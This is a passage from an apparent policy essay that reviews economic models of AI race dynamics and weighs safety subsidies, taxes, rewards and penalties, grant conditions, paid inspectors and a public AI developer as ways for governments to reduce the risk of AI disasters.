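| 57% | 55% | 20.2% |
| 32% | 60% | 20.2% |
| 17% | 65% | 19.9% |
| 8% | 70% | 19.2% |
| 0.07% | 90% | 10.9% |

Risk returns to its starting level only when the discount reaches about 83 percent. Most of the early increase in risk comes from the rival, whose system becomes less safe as it tries to keep up. To cut the risk by nearly half, the government would have to make computing power practically free for one firm. No existing safety programme offers a discount near that size, so a government that favours one firm would probably be at the top of this table. Even a subsidy that large might fail if the firm valued stronger systems for their own sake, because it would keep building them after its rivals fell away.

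### The stronger firm or the more careful one

Suppose one firm gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same computing power, and the government can halve the price of computing power for one of them. If θ is low, both firms are willing to pay for safety. Helping the stronger firm widens the gap, and the weaker firm cuts corners on safety to stay in the race, so the government does better to help the weaker one. If θ is high, both firms are reluctant to spend on safety, and a close race makes them more reluctant. The government then does better to help the stronger firm, because this eases the competitive pressure on it somewhat and the weaker firm would have cut corners anyway. At the highest values of θ that Jensen and colleagues show, the government does best to help neither firm.

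These results assume that any firm's system can cause a disaster. If only the winner's system can, a losing firm's shortcuts do no harm, and helping the stronger firm is better whenever θ is above −1, which covers every case except strong complementarity.

Whether the government should subsidize the more careful firm depends on why that firm is careful. It may be careful because it thinks safety is hard to achieve, while its rival wrongly thinks it is easy. In that case, if only the winner's system can cause a disaster, the government should help the careful firm when the rival is overconfident enough, but helping the overconfident firm can be safer when their beliefs are closer. If every firm's system can cause a disaster, helping the careful firm isn't reliably better, even when the gap in beliefs is large.

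Another kind of careful firm thinks a disaster would do it more harm. Jensen and colleagues find that under many settings it is better to help its less careful rival, because the rival is quicker to sacrifice safety under pressure. If the government helps the careful firm, the rival falls behind and cuts corners, and the careful firm may not be able to make up for that with its own spending. If the government helps the rival, the rival can be safer, and the careful firm won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. Helping the careful firm is better only if θ is fairly high and other conditions hold, such as computing power being expensive.

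A government would therefore need to know why a firm is careful, how much more careful it is than its rivals, and which firms' systems are dangerous. I doubt any government knows this about today's AI companies, which is a good reason not to favour one of them unless the subsidy is very large.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competitors take more risks when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played an imaginary AI race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end. Players tended to choose unsafe development after their opponent did. They also chose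 it more when behind than when ahead, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons. The experiment didn't support their registered hypothesis that players would act more safely when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 percent instead of 60. The players were also volunteers risking their own winnings, and a setback would have hurt nobody else. Still, the results fit the mechanism in Jensen's model, in which a subsidy that widens the gap makes the other firm more reckless.

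### Rewards and penalties

A government could reward whichever developers take precautions, or penalise those that don't, instead of choosing a firm in advance. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares these two approaches in a race between pairs of developers. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer doesn't pay for them and moves at a higher speed, s, but has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. The prize is large compared with the profits along the way, and developers that tie split it.

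Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones and keep the prize with probability 1 − p. Unsafe development is therefore better for the developers as a group if s(1 − p) > 1, or p < 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer also beats a safe one to the prize, and developers copy whoever does well, so most developers remain unsafe until p reaches 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, this gives three ranges:

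| Chance that an unsafe developer has a disaster | What developers do | What is best for them as a group | Effect of rewards | Effect of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Mostly unsafe | Unsafe | No harm | Can suppress useful innovation |
| 33% to 78% | Mostly unsafe | Safe | Help if they are large and cheap to give | Usually help at least as much |
| Above 78% | Mostly safe | Safe | Not needed | Not needed |

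In the model, the rewards and penalties come from other developers. A safe developer can reward another safe one by speeding it up, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. It can also penalize an unsafe one by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Either action also slows down the developer that takes it.

Penalties can work even when they slow safe developers as much as the unsafe one they target. If the penalty stops the unsafe developer completely, that developer never finishes, and safe development can win throughout the middle range. Rewards help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. When the giver loses 1.5 units and the recipient gains 3, rewarders can compete with unsafe developers once p is above 44 percent instead of 78. But rewarders never become common, because other safe developers accept rewards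 without giving any. Rewarders mainly help ordinary safe developers replace unsafe ones.

Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer than penalties when nobody knows how risky a technology is, because rewards don't suppress harmless innovation. Penalties work better when the risk is clearly high. The main weakness of rewards is that competitors in the race lose speed by giving them, which a government could avoid because it isn't racing.

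The argument for rewards is weaker for catastrophic risks. In this model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, and "the group" means the developers. If a disaster harmed everyone, unsafe development would be bad for society at much lower values of p, and penalties would suppress less harmless innovation. The reward is also extra speed, which in the model is harmless if the developer takes precautions. In effect, safe developers get a capability spillover that careless ones don't, which is better than giving it to everyone but could still lead to a dangerous system sooner.

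Tsoy points out that subsidies raise both safety investment and profits at the government's expense, while fines and audits need no extra public money but reduce the profits from AI and may slow its adoption. A funder who worries about disasters may not mind slower adoption.

### Lessons from pollution

In *Taxes versus subsidies*, a chapter of the 1988 book *The Theory of Environmental Policy*, the economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates compare a polluter who asks for a government subsidy to pollute less with a robber who wants his victims to cover the cost of giving up crime. They also note that a subsidy can reduce each firm's pollution but increase the industry's total.

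Kohn, in *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*, explains how paying factories to pollute less can increase total pollution. Suppose 100 factories emit 10 tonnes each, and the government starts paying for every tonne they avoid. Each factory cuts back to 9 tonnes, so the total falls to 900. But the payment also makes factories more profitable, so new ones open until competition lowers the price of their product enough to remove the extra profit. Customers buy more at the lower price. If 20 new factories open, the total is 120 × 9 = 1,080 tonnes, more than the original 1,000. A tax on each tonne would also make factories cut back, but it would make them less profitable, and some would close.

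Total pollution doesn't always rise. Kohn describes studies in which it falls because each factory pollutes less per unit of output as it shrinks, or because new factories drive up the pay of scarce managers. It can also fall if factories can install equipment that removes pollution without reducing output.

An AI safety subsidy could attract new developers in the same way, and a third firm added a lot of risk in the worked example. Scarce chips and researchers should limit how many enter, as scarce managers do in Kohn's account. The risk of attracting new developers is greatest when payments to companies grow with the amount of safety work they do, because these payments raise the profits of every developer that joins. A grant to a university attracts a new developer only if the published result makes a competitive system cheaper to build.

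In environmental economics, research subsidies have a better record when governments combine them with a tax. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, model an economy that can produce with clean or dirty technology. They find that the best policy uses both a carbon tax and research subsidies, because subsidies move scientists towards clean technology without an excessively high tax. In the model, the tax and subsidies can both be temporary if clean technology is a good enough substitute for dirty technology. Delaying the policy leads to a longer period of slow growth later.

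Taxes appear to change what companies research. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion et al.) uses car industry patents from 80 countries to show that firms develop more clean technology and less dirty technology when tax-inclusive fuel prices are higher. Firms also tend to stick with the kind they worked on before, so an early push can have lasting effects.

The worked example roughly illustrates how the combination might work for AI. In this table, θ is 1 and the "tax" is the example's law making firms pay their victims.

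| Research | Disaster probability without the law | Disaster probability with the law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 12.8% |
| Safety work 20% more productive | 18.2% | 12.0% |
| Safety work 20% and performance work 30% more productive | 20.7% | 13.2% |

Most of the benefit comes from the law. The law also halves the harm from the research with the large spillover and roughly halves the benefit of the pure safety research. A funder unsure how large a spillover will be has good reason to want such a law in place before subsidizing research.

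Many AI harms are harder to tax than pollution. A government can measure smoke as it leaves a chimney and charge for each tonne, but these harms are too diffuse or delayed for that, so there may be nothing to tax until after the disaster. No company could then pay for the damage, which limits how much a liability law can raise its costs. The players in the race experiment also didn't respond to a higher maximum chance of losing their winnings, which suggests that a threat of later losses may not be enough by itself.

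A government could tax something it can observe, such as computing power. In the worked example, a 43 percent tax on performance computing would give the same 18.3 percent disaster probability as a subsidy covering 30 percent of the cost of safety, if the government could tell performance computing from safety computing. Above the threshold, the tax would work better because it would also make firms build less. But the tax requires the same distinction between safety and performance as the subsidy, and firms would have the same reason to mislabel their work.

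Clean technology can also replace dirty technology, as an electric car replaces a petrol car, so the subsidies in the environmental model can end. Companies use safety methods to build capable AI systems rather than to replace them, and each stronger system may need new safety work.

### Conditions on the money

A grant is a contract, so a government can attach conditions that it couldn't easily impose by law. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) extends the earlier race model by letting developers agree to act safely and penalizing only those who break the agreement. A developer that never agreed can take risks openly without a penalty. But most safe developers in the model take precautions only when their opponent has also agreed, so a developer that refuses gives up the chance of a safe race.

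This approach produces more safe behaviour than penalties for everyone when risk is in the middle range, and it doesn't suppress innovation when risk is low. A government that subsidises safety could apply it by making recipients who break their promises repay more than they received. The objection is that the most reckless developers won't apply. This matters more for catastrophes than for everyday harms, because a single developer outside the scheme could cause a catastrophe.

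Any subsidy restricted to safety research gives companies a reason to describe capability work as safety work. Suppose a government pays 30 percent of the cost of safety research, and a company moves $50 million of borderline projects, such as work on more reliable agents, into its safety budget. The company receives $15 million for research it was already doing. The payment produces no direct safety gain, and the company can spend it on building a more capable system.

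It is hard to catch companies relabelling capability research as safety research. Gan notes that governments can detect and count chips, and cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training or running a model, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. He also quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". A strict definition of safety research would reduce relabelling, but it would also exclude real safety work that improves performance, such as RLHF in its early years. Subsidising universities and non-profits avoids most of the problem, because they have no large capability budget to relabel.

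If the money goes to companies, a funder could ask them to match it with their own computing power and specify where that computing power should come from. In Gan's model, taking it from capability research delays the next system, while taking it from customers does not delay any new capabilities. Gan finds that if customers would get less than about 64 percent of the chips once the takeoff period ends, some of the matching computing power should come from capability research. He also finds that companies should do more of the safety work early, because knowledge gained early makes every later system safer. This condition changes the direct gain and possibly the arrival date, but the funder would need to see how the company uses all its chips.

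A funder could pay only after someone has verified that a system is safer. This protects the direct gain in safety, because work relabelled as safety research earns nothing unless it makes a system safer. Jensen and colleagues suggest that future research consider a version in which firms get cheap computing power in return for promising a certain level of safety.

It is hard to pay inspectors in a way that rewards careful work. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators who inspect AI companies and choose whether to invest in good tools. A careful regulator, which invests in them, spends 1 unit more per company than a careless one, which never catches unsafe companies. Companies can see which kind of regulator they have. Suppose they behave safely only if it is careful. The table shows what each regulator earns per company if the government's payment is 2.

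| When the government pays | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 2 |
| Only for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Always, unless the regulator missed an unsafe company | 1 | 0 |

A flat payment to regulators rewards careless ones as much as careful ones because the government can't tell them apart. A bounty for catching unsafe companies also fails, because careful regulators deter companies so well that they have nobody left to catch. Only a payment that regulators lose when they miss something makes care worthwhile. Bova and colleagues warn against making the payments too generous, since too much inspection can slow companies down when the risks are low. The larger problem is that the government needs its own experts to find out what regulators have missed. If a fault shows up only in a catastrophe, the government would find out too late.

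A subsidy is more likely to work if it favours evaluation and monitoring, meaning tests and tools that track what a system does. Funding these avoids most of the capability spillover and can make developers more cautious. One objection is Wei Dai's worry that fixing visible faults leads developers to release systems sooner.

Tests also don't reduce the rewards of being first. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed or set penalties. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies Gan's racing model to the accord and finds that the audits may increase companies' safety efforts but won't slow the race, since each company still gains as much from speeding up. Paying for better audits would have the same limitation.

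**A limit on speed.** A funder could pay only developers that agree not to exceed a certain pace. This changes the arrival date and stops the developers who sign from turning cheaper safety into extra speed, but it does little unless all the leading developers agree. In Gan's model with three laboratories, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down if the prize for winning is more than three times the value that each laboratory would keep anyway, and speed up if it is less. With four laboratories, the threshold is eight times.

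The subsidy would also have to be large. A laboratory under a common rule would accept an extra month of delay if it lowered the total danger by 0.25 percent, in the same units as Gan's earlier figures. A racing laboratory would require 8.3 percent, 33 times as much, because it would lose ground to its rivals. A grant would have to make up most of that difference for a laboratory competing to lead a very large industry, and existing safety grants are far too small to do so.

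The leading firm may agree to a subsidy's conditions for less money. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes one pattern that can sustain cooperation, in which the firm behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. A leader that far ahead gives up less by waiting, so a funder could pay it to pause sooner. But if the subsidised research advances faster, the pause also ends sooner, and advanced AI arrives earlier at the expense of some of the safety gain.

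### A public developer

A government could also build advanced AI itself, through an organisation that cares about safety and doesn't need the profits. Jensen and colleagues say their warnings about helping careful firms don't apply to a developer that cares only about safety, because the firms they model all want to win and value safety only as a way to keep the prize. Such a developer wouldn't spend the subsidy on competing or have a reason to relabel its findings, which would be public from the start.

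The objection to a public developer is that it would add another competitor. If its systems were powerful enough to matter, they would add their own risk of disaster and might make companies feel that they were falling behind. In Gan's model, each additional competitor makes the others race harder, so a small public developer could be worse than none. Funding one large enough to win outright would amount to the huge subsidy to a single firm in Jensen's model. The recipient would be careful, but the cost would be enormous.

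A public laboratory that studies systems without trying to build the strongest one can produce a direct safety gain with little spillover, and it doesn't threaten anyone's lead. It would need access to the companies' strongest systems, which a government could require as a condition of funding those companies.
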